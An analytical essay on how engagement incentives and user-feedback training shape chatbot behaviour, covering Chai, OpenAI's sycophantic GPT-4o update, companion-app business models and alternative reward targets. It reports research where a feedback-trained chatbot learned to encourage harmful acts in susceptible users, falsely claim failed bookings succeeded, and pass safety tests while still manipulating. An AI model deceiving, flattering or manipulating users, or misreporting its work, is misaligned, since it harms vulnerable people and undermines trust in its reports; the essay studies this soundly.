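Of the rewards Chai used to train its chatbots, the one that lengthened conversations most improved retention least. Users came back more often to a chatbot trained to give replies they wouldn't ask to replace, even though their conversations with it were barely longer. Asking for a different reply is a kind of complaint, so this result gives some support to the view that consumer demand favors quality.

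But Chai didn't ask users whether they were glad to have come back. The chatbot was also built on GPT-J, a small model from 2021, so much of the gain may have come from screening out dull or incoherent replies. Modern models rarely give such replies, so a company using one would have to increase retention in some other way.

Users' star ratings were less useful to Chai than their behaviour. About 84% of ratings were the maximum four stars, and reward models trained on them lengthened conversations by less than 10%.

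In De Freitas's later audit of how companion apps reply to goodbyes, Chai had the lowest rate of manipulative replies among the five apps that gave any. Chai may have changed its training by then, so the audit doesn't show how its engagement reward affected these replies.

### When a few users reward harmful replies

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) tested what could happen if a company trained a chatbot on thumbs-ups alone. The researchers started with a small Llama 3 model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other AI models played the users and gave the feedback. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the chatbot to produce more of what the simulated users liked and less of what they disliked.

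Within a few rounds, the chatbot learned harmful ways to please people:

- When users in therapy-style conversations wanted to take drugs or commit violence, it encouraged them.
- When a tool for booking tickets failed, it claimed that the booking had gone through, or tried to talk the user out of the trip.
- When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it left out the risks.
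- When users expressed political opinions, it agreed strongly, however extreme they were.

In these experiments, every user rewarded the bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues then repeated the therapy conversations with a mixture of users, most of whom preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful replies, the chatbot learned to recognize them from their personal details and gave them harmful replies, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

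A model that can tell people apart can treat these users differently from the other 98% and earn a thumbs-up from both groups, so the majority's feedback needn't override theirs. Heidhues and Kőszegi modelled sellers who deliberately sort customers by how naive they are. Here the model learned to sort users during training, although nobody had asked for this.

The usual safeguards didn't work well. Adding safety examples to the training barely reduced the harmful behaviour, but it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another AI model to filter out harmful conversations before training helped more, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

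The experiment can't show how common such feedback is among real people, because Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that made simulated users approve of harmful replies. They also gave the susceptible users personal details that implied they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Susceptible real users would be harder to identify from one message, though a companion with months of conversations has much more evidence. Thumbs-ups were also the only reward, whereas companies like OpenAI combine them with other signals.

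### The GPT-4o update

A milder version of the problem reached hundreds of millions of people six months later. OpenAI had made GPT-4o the default model in ChatGPT in May 2024. According to the Journal report that Low reposts, GPT-4o owed much of its popularity to training on users' choices between pairs of replies, a method staff called "local user preference optimization", or LUPO.

Early versions with a lot of this training barely improved on tests of science and reasoning. But they did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors compare two models' answers and pick the one they prefer. The number of daily ChatGPT users also rose by what one person who worked on the model called "a 'wow' bump". OpenAI kept using these signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that relying on them too much could make the model unsafe.

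OpenAI's April 2025 update combined several changes that had each looked useful on their own, including fresher data, better use of memory and a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In the invented example, too, two changes that are harmless separately make the model flatter users when combined.

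Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy to resolve the disagreement, and it decided to trust the users, which it later called "the wrong call".

The update reached everyone by Friday 25 April. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects some replies that users reported. ChatGPT praised a plan to sell "shit on a stick" as a business. When someone said they had stopped taking their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, it replied that it was proud of them. On Sunday night, OpenAI changed the standing instructions the model reads before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

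In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed its focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. On 2 May, it published a second explanation with details of the reward signals. The two explanations are compatible, but only the second makes clear that testers had warned OpenAI before the release and that it chose to follow the A/B result instead.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) investigated the episode for the New York Times in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Their report drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. The Decoder summarizes their findings in *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*. One candidate for the update, known inside the company as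 "HH", won the A/B tests because its users came back more often. The team responsible for ChatGPT's manner tried it and warned that it was too sycophantic, but managers released it anyway.

OpenAI's account differs from the newspaper's. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more worried about tone and style. If the newspaper is right, the company had been told exactly what was wrong. The newspaper also reports that daily and weekly return rates had become ChatGPT's main measures of success, while OpenAI refers more vaguely to "positive signals" from users. On the newspaper's account, the update is a clear case of an A/B test selecting for retention despite objections from people who had talked to the model.

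Restoring the earlier version didn't solve the problem, because that version was also somewhat sycophantic. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had been getting emails since March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them in a way nobody else had. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalized and three who died. OpenAI and some others say it is unclear how much chatbots cause such crises, since some of these people might have become ill anyway.

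### Users ask for the old model back

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it described as "less effusively agreeable". Many users were furious. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose author said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression and had a warmth that felt human. Within days, Sam Altman promised to bring the model back, and OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers.

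Commercial pressure then pushed OpenAI further towards warmth. According to The Decoder, the head of ChatGPT told staff in October that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that GPT-5 wasn't connecting with users. The company aimed to raise its daily users by 5% by the end of the year. In December, after Google's Gemini 3 overtook OpenAI on LM Arena, Altman asked staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". Training on this kind of data had made GPT-4o sycophantic. OpenAI told the Journal that it balances user feedback with expert review and safety testing, and that it had adjusted its training so that feedback would not carry too much weight.

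OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. OpenAI (2026) said that subscribers who preferred GPT-4o's warmth had influenced the personality of its newer models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Users could now choose a "Friendly" style and adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT was.

The 0.1% figure understates GPT-4o's popularity, because only paying customers could still choose it. If OpenAI calculated the percentage from ChatGPT's weekly users, 0.1% is about 900,000 people, or nearly 2% of subscribers. Subscribers also had to pick the old model from a menu, and few people change a default setting.

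Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that the retirement set off another revolt, partly because users found the newer model cold. The campaign group #keep4o rejected the description of GPT-4o as excessively flattering and said that people relied on it for professional, creative and clinical stability, but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision.

Demand therefore pushed OpenAI in both directions. It withdrew an update within days when users complained about flattery, and restored a warmer model just as quickly when users complained about coldness. The complaints may have come from different people. Someone who uses ChatGPT to check a contract has little use for a model that praises everything, while someone who confides in it every night may have felt they had lost a friend. Letting each user choose how warm the model is could satisfy both, but the people who choose the warmest setting may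 also be the most likely to become dependent on it.

The episode is weaker evidence of a self-correcting market than it might seem. Neither of OpenAI's explanations mentions a fall in use during the sycophantic update, and the A/B test had suggested that use would rise. Public ridicule and a few alarming screenshots prompted the correction. A small companion app with the same fault might never get that kind of attention, and its own figures would make the update look like a success.

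### Do people prefer to be flattered?

People often object to flattery when they recognize it, as the reaction to GPT-4o showed, but experiments suggest that they like it when they don't. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 widely used models approved of what people had done 49% more often than humans did, on average. The models also took the user's side in 51% of a set of Reddit disputes in which the community had decided that the person posting was in the wrong.

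The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of these disputes and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that did one or the other. The flattering chatbot approved of people's behaviour about as often as leading commercial models do. The table shows how flattery changed participants' answers, in points on seven-point scales.

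| Measure | Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | Imagined dispute, advice labelled human or AI | Own dispute, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologize or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of asking the same source again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

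One conversation with the flattering adviser made people surer of themselves and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted that adviser more and were more eager to use it again. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received disapproving replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattering ones.

A friendly tone made no clear difference to how participants judged the dispute. Companies may therefore not fix sycophancy by making a model sound less friendly, since a dry reply that takes the user's side may be just as misleading. Participants trusted advice labelled as AI less than advice labelled as human, but flattery swayed them about as much either way.

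The comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of flattery, because it sets flattering replies against disapproving ones. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral version, and found that people often took neutral replies as approval. In the live chats, nobody else had judged who was at fault, so some participants may have been in the right, and the disapproving chatbot could have talked them into apologies they didn't owe. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, which avoid this problem because the Reddit community had already judged the person to be in the wrong.

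The last two rows of the table matter most to a company. A reward model trained on these quality ratings would favour flattery, and so would an A/B test if people returned as often as they said they would. Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem.

But the participants were not knowingly choosing flattery. Many described the flattering chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest", so they seem to have valued it because they mistook it for an impartial judge. Their ratings are therefore weak evidence of what they would prefer on reflection. Each participant also saw only one kind of reply and rated it straight away. Someone who read both kinds, or who had lost a friend after following the flattering advice, might rate them differently, but the company would already have collected the thumbs-up.

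## Do subscriptions remove the incentive to hold users?

A company can learn from clicks and return visits which replies keep people talking. But every reply has a cost, so whether the company wants people to keep talking depends on how it makes money.

Subscriptions can still give companies a reason to keep users attached, because subscribers decide every month whether to renew, and those who are attached to a companion may renew for longer. But someone who has already paid $20 for the month brings in no more money by chatting for another hour, and the company has to pay for the computing.

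### What another hour is worth

Suppose an hour of chat takes 60 messages and costs the seller 10 cents in computing. The table shows what the seller gains if a user stays one more hour. All the figures are invented.

| How the seller charges | Income from the extra hour | Gain after computing costs |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | 15 cents from ads | 5 cents |
| Flat monthly fee | Nothing | A loss of 10 cents |
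| Pay per message | 60 cents, at 1 cent a message | 50 cents |
| In-app purchases | 20 cents, if one hour in 50 leads to a $10 purchase | 10 cents |

Sellers who charge per message have the strongest reason to prolong a conversation, even during a quarrel like the one Chen and Hiniker heard about.

When an app sells in-app purchases, we can learn little from the average about where the money comes from. *The Limits of Artificial Companionship* (Figueroa, 2026) mentions a man who spent $10,000 on purchases for a virtual girlfriend. A seller earning 20 cents per hour of chat would need 50,000 hours to make that much, so it may gain more from finding such customers than from getting all users to chat longer.

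Cheaper computing makes long conversations more attractive to every seller. If an hour of conversation cost 1 cent instead of 10, the advertiser would gain 14 cents from it and the flat-fee seller would lose only 1 cent. The cost is still substantial. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent 48% of its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, down from 251% in early 2025.

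### A flat fee rewards attachment

Suppose a companion costs $20 a month. A light user chats for 40 minutes a night, which costs the seller $2 a month, and cancels after four months. An attached heavy user chats for two hours a night, which costs the seller $6 a month, and stays for eight months. The third row shows a user who is just as attached but chats for only 40 minutes a night.

| Subscriber | Profit per month | Months subscribed | Total profit |
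|---|---|---|---|
| Light user | $18 | 4 | $72 |
| Attached heavy user | $14 | 8 | $112 |
| Attached light user | $18 | 8 | $144 |

The heavy user is less profitable each month but brings in $40 more overall. The seller makes more profit if attachment keeps this user subscribed for just over five months instead of four. Computing costs therefore do little to deter sellers from making a companion clingy.

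A company that charges a flat fee profits most from users who are attached enough to keep paying but use the product lightly, like gym members who rarely come. If a companion wound conversations down after 40 minutes and its users stayed subscribed just as long, the company would earn $32 more per user than if the companion kept them talking for two hours. So a subscription can reward a company for limiting use, but only if people who use the companion less don't also cancel sooner.

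The evidence is mixed. Zhang and colleagues found that intensive users of Character.AI were the most likely to stay, although people who like an app will naturally use it more and keep it longer. In the Oxford trial, sessions were short, but relationship-seeking versions still made people sadder to part with them, so a company may be able to increase attachment without increasing use.

In Ichihashi and Kim's model, platforms that earn money only by charging users choose zero addictiveness, but users decide whether to join before they become attached. Real subscribers decide again every month, and by then some would find it painful to leave.

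Many subscriptions aren't really flat-rate, either. Anthropic has sold its Claude Max plan as offering "5x or 20x more usage" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says*). A judge has allowed part of a lawsuit over whether that pitch misled customers to proceed. When a seller prices plans by usage, people who keep hitting their limit have a reason to upgrade, so heavy use brings in money.

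### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. Adults see them on the free version and on Go, a plan that cost $8 a month when it launched in America, so some subscribers see ads too. The more expensive plans have none. By October the ads had reached 89 countries, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026).

So far ads earn little per person. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put advertising revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion in August, when ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users. That is about a dollar a year per user, which a subscriber at $20 a month pays in a day and a half. At the invented cost of 10 cents an hour, a dollar would cover only ten hours of chat a year, so someone who talks to the free version for two hours every night probably loses OpenAI money.

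OpenAI expects to earn more from its free users. The Information reported a projection of $110 billion in revenue through 2030 from people who don't pay for ChatGPT, probably including income from shopping. Spread over five years and a billion users, that would be $22 per user per year. OpenAI would then lose more revenue when a free user leaves.

OpenAI's ad pricing makes long conversations less valuable than long sessions are on social media. Most campaigns now bid for clicks or for outcomes such as purchases. Osmundson (2026) explains in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that the ad system infers the user's intent from several turns of the conversation and then runs an auction. A ten-minute conversation about choosing a tent could therefore earn more than an evening spent talking about a divorce.

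OpenAI also tries to keep ads away from the conversations that most resemble companionship. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) ruled out ads near health, mental health and politics during the test, and *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) describes later safeguards meant to keep ads out of emotionally vulnerable conversations. If these measures work, OpenAI earns no ad revenue from those conversations. It may still benefit from them indirectly, because a person who comes back every night for company is also likely to ask ChatGPT about things like recipes, where ads can appear.

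Free ChatGPT users can turn off ads in exchange for fewer messages a day. OpenAI presents this as a choice about advertising, but someone who wants to use ChatGPT less could also use it as a commitment device.

### Time spent and return visits

OpenAI says in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." In an earlier post, quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI says they are no longer optimizing ChatGPT to keep you chatting*, OpenAI told users that it wanted them to use ChatGPT when it was helpful and "not use it when it isn't".

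The statement is plausible because OpenAI gains little from extra usage time alone. Subscribers pay the same however long they chat, and most advertisers pay for clicks or sales. But the internal targets the New York Times uncovered were for return rates and daily users.

Both accounts can be true. Someone who opens ChatGPT for three minutes counts as a daily user, and so does someone who stays for three hours. OpenAI has promised not to pursue time spent, the measure that earns it the least, but the promise doesn't cover return visits, which both subscriptions and advertising depend on.

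Return visits are a better sign of usefulness than minutes of use, since people keep coming back to a good calculator. But users also come back when they are attached.

The Times's reporting describes OpenAI before it published its advertising principles in January 2026, so its targets may have changed. A commentary that month in Advisor Perspectives (2026) judged the pledge about users' time harder to keep than OpenAI's other promises about advertising. The advertising business could add pressure to break the pledge, since its annualized revenue in August was well below the $2.5 billion target for 2026 reported in SentiSense's *OpenAI's ChatGPT ads reach a $1 billion run rate*. Outsiders could check the pledge if OpenAI published the measures it uses to choose between versions of ChatGPT.

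### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic has decided not to put ads in its assistant, Claude. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* gives the example of someone who mentions sleeping badly. An assistant can look for the cause, but ads would also give it a reason to look for something to sell. Anthropic argues that even ads kept separate from the answers would reward the company for getting people to stay longer and return more often, although the most useful conversation may be short.

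Anthropic's accounts are consistent with this so far. In October 2026 the company filed to sell shares to the public, reporting revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year. Rijo found that all of this revenue came from metered use and subscriptions, and found no sign in the filing of plans for advertising.

But part of Anthropic's argument applies to its own subscriptions, since a monthly fee also rewards return visits. The company is less exposed to this incentive than OpenAI because it sells mostly to businesses, which provided about 80% of its revenue according to a June estimate by PitchBook (2026).

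Anthropic could also change its policy against advertising, and has promised to explain why if it does. Programmatic Spain's *Anthropic mantiene su rechazo a la publicidad* suggests that the share sale and the company's spending commitments could test the policy. Those commitments include at least $269 billion for computing, by Rijo's count. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that, as a public benefit corporation, the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. This lets its directors turn down advertising revenue but doesn't require them to.

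### Companies that sell companionship

Companies that sell companionship more directly tend to combine several sources of income.

Meta gets about 98% of its revenue from advertising, according to Advisor Perspectives. In October 2025 it announced that it would use people's conversations with its AI to choose the ads and posts they see on Facebook and Instagram. A chat can therefore earn Meta money even if it contains no ads, because it reveals what the person might buy.

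xAI added animated companions to its Grok app in July 2025, at first for subscribers paying $30 a month. The best known, Ani, had an affection score that rose as users chatted with her. Higher scores unlocked more revealing outfits. Subscribers paid a flat fee, but the score gave them a reason to keep coming back.

**Replika** offers friendship for free, charges for romance and other features, and sells virtual currency. Figueroa describes a test by the researcher Claire Boine, who had set her companion to be a friend. Within three minutes and sixteen messages, it said it missed her and offered a selfie. The picture was suggestive but blurred, and she would have had to subscribe to see it clearly.

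**Character.AI** launched a subscription at $9.99 a month in 2023 and later added advertising to its free version.

A flat fee doesn't determine how a companion treats people who haven't paid yet, as Replika's selfie shows. The seller loses money on their conversations until they subscribe, so it has a reason to make them attached, or at least curious, as early as possible.

### Adverts in the voice of a friend

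Figueroa, a legal scholar at Durham University, argues that the law should forbid undisclosed promotion inside conversations with companions, even when users pay for the service. He starts from the premise that people tell a companion things, and listen to its replies, because they want comfort or understanding rather than to shop.

He then applies the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that each social setting has its own rules about who may use information and for what. For example, a patient expects a doctor to pass test results to a specialist but not to a mattress company.

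On this view, a companion that recommends a product without disclosing that the company is paid for it breaks the rules in two ways. The company uses what the user confided to choose what to sell, and the user mistakes the sales pitch for concern. Ordinary targeted advertising has to infer people's worries from their clicks, but a companion's users have already written theirs down. Figueroa accepts that a single advert may do little economic harm, but he worries that at scale the practice would change what people can expect from this kind of conversation.

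The argument is strongest for hidden promotion and weaker for a labelled ad below an answer, which is what OpenAI began with. Labels may become less effective as ads become more like conversations. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of "Sponsored Agents", which people can talk to after clicking an ad. Users know at the start that a business is paying for the agent, but they could forget this if they enjoy talking to it.

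A ban on hidden adverts would also still let companies use the companion to sell its own paid features. Figueroa sees Replika's selfie as a similar confusion of friendship and commerce, but Boine almost certainly noticed that she was being asked to pay. Some lonely people can't afford a subscription and might accept ads in return for a free companion. Surveys could test whether they would still feel betrayed by the ads.

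### Employers choose before anyone is tempted

The way businesses choose AI resembles reflective preference. An employer or software developer usually picks a model before the work begins, tests it on the tasks they need done and looks at the results afterwards. The person who signs the contract is also different from the user who might be tempted to keep chatting late at night.

This changes what sellers boast about. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors Claude Opus 5.5 had cut customers' cost per task by 40% compared with Opus 5. A companion app probably wouldn't announce that its users now need less time with it.

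Metered prices do give the seller a reason to pad its answers, as charging per message does, but the customer's bill discourages this. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) describes companies objecting to their AI spending, and an executive who warns that they will switch to cheaper models. It also repeats a consultant's story of a client who accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. If the story is true, businesses can overuse AI on a very large scale, but they do notice the expense.

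However, employers judge AI models by the results they bring the employer. A company comparing models on cost per task would have no reason to notice if using them made its staff lonelier, as the experiment by Zhao and colleagues suggests it can.

Some business buyers also want engagement. A companion app that rents a model from a larger company usually pays by the amount of text the model processes, and may judge the model by how many of the app's users come back. The larger company then earns more when the app keeps people chatting late into the night, even if that company has ruled out advertising and doesn't sell a companion itself.

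### Agents that finish the job

Consumer agents could bring some of the same discipline to individuals. OpenAI's agents, Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases. OpenAI opened them to people on its $20 plan in December 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. Meta's rival agent, Muse, gained more than 10 million accounts in the United States and Canada in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*.

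People can judge an agent by whether it completed a task correctly, such as booking the right train, and they want to spend as little time as possible supervising it. Under a flat fee, the seller also wants tasks finished quickly, because they cost less to run. If the seller took a commission on purchases instead, it would gain from completed tasks but also from unnecessary purchases, so the risk would be overspending rather than overlong conversations.

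Agents can keep customers who feel no emotional attachment to them, because switching is a nuisance for someone who has connected their email, calendar and bank card. That might make clinginess unnecessary, but it would also make customers less likely to leave a seller whose agent became clingy anyway.

### One model in both markets

OpenAI and Anthropic sell much the same models to businesses and to people who want someone to talk to. If business customers bring in most of the money, their preference for short, accurate answers could restrain how the models behave with everyone else. Consumer preferences can also affect the models people use for work. GPT-4o's flattery, for example, reached people who used ChatGPT only for work.

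Revenue may be a poor guide to whether businesses or consumers have more influence, because they affect the model in different ways. By default, neither company trains on its business customers' conversations, so business demand affects the model mainly through the tasks that developers choose to test and train it on. Consumers' thumbs-ups and choices between replies can go straight into the reward signal. Businesses may therefore have less direct effect on the model's manner than consumers do, even though they choose more carefully.

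A model trained on both kinds of demand could still behave differently in each setting. In simulations by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot learned to tell its users apart. A shared model could likewise learn to finish spreadsheet tasks quickly but prolong conversations with someone whose partner has just left them. An employer who tested it only on spreadsheets would have no reason to ask the seller to change it.

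## What should companion and assistant models be trained on instead?

Kirk and colleagues point out that developers train models to win approval in brief, isolated conversations, but people use them for months. Training on immediate approval can also reward conversations that leave users less in charge of their own beliefs and decisions. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of real conversations with AI assistants, found that users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower them in this way.

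A company that wanted to serve its users' reflective preferences could train on at least six other things.

| Training target | How a company could measure it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Later ratings | Ask a random sample of users how satisfied they are after a month | Delay, and few answers |
| Verdicts on past conversations | Show users a conversation from last week and ask if they are glad they had it | Users' time, and the discomfort of rereading a bad night |
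| Goals set in advance | Ask users what they want and how long they plan to stay, then compare | An extra step before each conversation |
| Willingness to pay | Let users choose between another month's access and various sums of money | Payments to people who give up access |
| Outcomes outside the chat | Survey loneliness, sleep and time with friends, or check whether a task succeeded | Large trials and very private data |
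| Written principles | Have another AI model grade each reply against a written standard | Little money, but someone has to write the standard |

### Turning a slow answer into a score

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every reply. Someone who rates a companion after a month may have had a thousand replies from it, and the rating doesn't show which of them helped.

One solution is to use later ratings only to choose between versions of a model. The company gives each version to a random group of users, waits a month, and releases the one they rate higher. Another is to train a reward model to predict the later rating from the conversation, so that it can score replies immediately.

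Recommendation systems have a similar problem, since it can take weeks to learn whether a suggestion was good. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes a method that makes a prediction from early signals and updates it as later results come in. In an A/B test on a service with hundreds of millions of users, the method worked better than relying on early signals alone or waiting for the final result.

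Training on predicted later ratings is riskier for a chatbot than for a recommendation system. A recommendation system picks from things that already exist, but a chatbot writes new replies, so training can find replies that score well with the reward model but wouldn't please the user a month later. The signal may also be too narrow. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that predicts how often users will give a reply a "love" reaction. Across ten past updates, its predictions had a 0.95 correlation with real reactions, and those reactions correlated with long-term retention. But the reactions mostly captured positive tone, and the paper recommends using them only alongside checks on helpfulness and accuracy.

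Later ratings are also sparse. A company would need roughly 6,300 answers for each of two versions to detect a difference of 0.05 standard deviations between them, about the size of the effects on well-being in the experiments described earlier. If one user in ten answers, it would have to ask 63,000 people per version. OpenAI could do this every week, but most companion apps don't have enough users to do it once.

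### Why later ratings are not enough

A company that surveys its current users after a month misses everyone who has left. In this invented example, two companions each start with 100 users, and each user would rate their companion out of 100.

| | Clingy companion | Calm companion |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 60, who rate it 80 | 70, who rate it 70 |
| Dissatisfied users | 40, who rate it 30 | 30, who rate it 50 |
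| Average of everyone who started | 60 | 64 |
| Dissatisfied users who leave before the survey | 30 | 10 |
| Average of those who remain | 73 | 66 |

The calm companion is better on average, but the clingy one scores higher in the survey because it drove away most of the people who disliked it. A model trained on this survey could improve its score by driving unhappy users away faster.

The company could pay users who have left to answer the survey. If it can't reach them, it can at least calculate how much their answers could change the result. Here, if everyone who left would have given the same rating, the clingy companion would keep its lead once their ratings were counted only if that rating were above 40.

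Reaching everyone doesn't solve the other problem, that people can come to approve of whatever they are attached to. A model can raise next month's ratings by giving people what they wanted at the start or by changing what they want, a possibility Kirk and colleagues raised. Someone who downloads a companion to get over a breakup may decide after two months that they would rather talk to it than date anyone. They might rate it 95, and a reward model trained on that rating would score the companion highly.

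Asking people to rate a companion after a week without it might help, because the habit would have time to weaken. But some people would spend the week missing it, and their ratings would depend more on wanting it than on liking it.

### Verdicts and plans

Asking about particular conversations gives a company much more to train on than one rating a month. It also rewards advice that turns out to be good. The user with the weak business plan may have enjoyed the flattery at the time, but will probably feel differently after losing their savings.

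People's judgments in hindsight are also biased. People tend to remember how an experience ended, so a model trained on these judgments could learn to end every conversation pleasantly. People also defend their past decisions. Cheng and colleagues found that flattery made participants more confident that they were right. Someone who never apologized to a friend because a chatbot took their side may still think it gave good advice. A company could reduce this bias by showing the user two replies to their old message without revealing which one they received.

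Training a model on goals that users set in advance avoids relying on their hindsight. If a user says at 8:00 that they want to talk for half an hour, the company can reward the model for winding down at 8:30. The most obvious way for the model to game this reward is to steer users toward vaguer goals, such as "let's see how it goes". The company should therefore ask about goals outside the chat, before the companion has said anything.

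Keeping to a plan doesn't show that the plan was good. The sports bettors in the experiment by Brown and colleagues predicted their betting fairly well and still bet too much, because they were wrong about the odds. A plan can also be too strict, as when someone sets aside half an hour and then gets terrible news.

Users' plans and their later verdicts work better together than separately. The company could penalize the model for a long conversation only if the user had planned a shorter one and regretted the extra time the next day. It wouldn't have to settle which self should win, because the penalty would apply only when the user's plan and later judgment agree. This rule would miss people who have become too attached to regret the extra time, but it would rarely penalize a model for a conversation that someone needed.

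### Paying to keep it

Measuring willingness to pay has an advantage over asking users what they value, because their choices involve real money. Researchers can offer someone a choice between another month's access and $10, $20 or $50, and carry out one of the choices at random so that the person has a reason to answer honestly. Training a model on the results would not reward it for stretching out a conversation that the user doesn't value.

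Training on willingness to pay would reward a companion for being better company, but also for making the user feel unable to cope without it, because people may pay most for what they are most afraid of losing. It would also give rich users more influence than poor ones.

What users will pay also depends on what else they can get. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 18 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support, eight of whom also kept a diary for four weeks. Many had turned to chatbots because therapy was too expensive or had long waiting lists. They valued the support, but several kept using the chatbots despite worrying about dependence or one-sided validation. One wished they had a person to talk to instead and said they wouldn't wish their situation on anybody. If waiting lists for therapy doubled, these people would probably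 pay more for the same chatbot.

Asking people what they would pay for a feature would be more informative than asking what they would pay for the whole companion. If users would pay an extra $2 a month for a version that lets them leave when they say goodnight, the company learns something about how they want the companion to behave, regardless of how much they need it.

### Life outside the chat

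For an assistant, an outcome outside the chat can be simple, such as whether the code ran or the train ticket was for the right day. For a companion, it might be whether the user is sleeping better or seeing friends. These outcomes come closest to what matters, and a model can't improve them just by being charming.

If a company trains a companion on users' survey answers about their lives, the companion may raise the scores by repeatedly telling users how well they are doing, without changing anything else in their lives. Phone records of sleep or movement would be harder to influence, but few people would want a companion company to have them.

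Effects on well-being are also small and slow to appear. Even a month of warmth had no clear effect in the Oxford trial, so well-being is a poor guide to small design changes, such as adding one more joke per conversation. It would work better as a veto: a company could choose between versions on other grounds but refuse to release any that left people lonelier.

### Letting another model grade the replies

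Written principles solve the problem of speed. The company writes down how the model should behave, and a second model scores each reply against those principles. It can score millions of replies a day, before any user sees them.

The model can learn to say what earns high grades. A companion might tell the user to ring a friend, then immediately ask a question that keeps them talking until midnight. A grader that reads one conversation at a time also can't tell that this is the thirtieth night in a row. The model's grades could then improve without much change in its behaviour, as happened with safety tests in experiments by Williams and colleagues.

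It is probably most practical to score individual replies against written principles, and to use the slower measures to check whether the principles are working. If a model scores well with the grader but its users keep spending longer on it than they meant to and regretting it, the company should change the principles.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have promised

In a post after the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight but didn't name a measure. In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), the company said it cared less about time spent than about whether people left having done what they came for. It also said it watched whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT was useful. Neither post gives results for long-term satisfaction or says how much weight it carries in training.

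The August post also announced reminders to take a break during long sessions. The sample reminder has a "Keep chatting" button, so it is a gentle version of the time limit with an extension button.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public rulebook for model behavior, is more specific. Users can override many of its rules, but neither they nor companies building on OpenAI's models can switch off the rule on "real-world ties", which forbids any relationship that undermines the user's capacity or desire for human relationships. The model also may not flirt first or escalate emotional closeness unprompted. If a user says they are lonely, it can offer to talk and ask what would help, but it shouldn't say that it wishes it could hold them. Read literally, this would stop a companion app built on an OpenAI model from selling a romantic partner that initiates flirting.

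Another rule forbids the model from pursuing revenue for OpenAI. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes this as a commitment to optimize replies for users' benefit and not for "non-beneficial time-on-site". That leaves OpenAI to decide which time is beneficial. The company also says the rulebook is partly a target, usually no more than three months ahead of how its models behave. It has released tests that show how well successive models comply.

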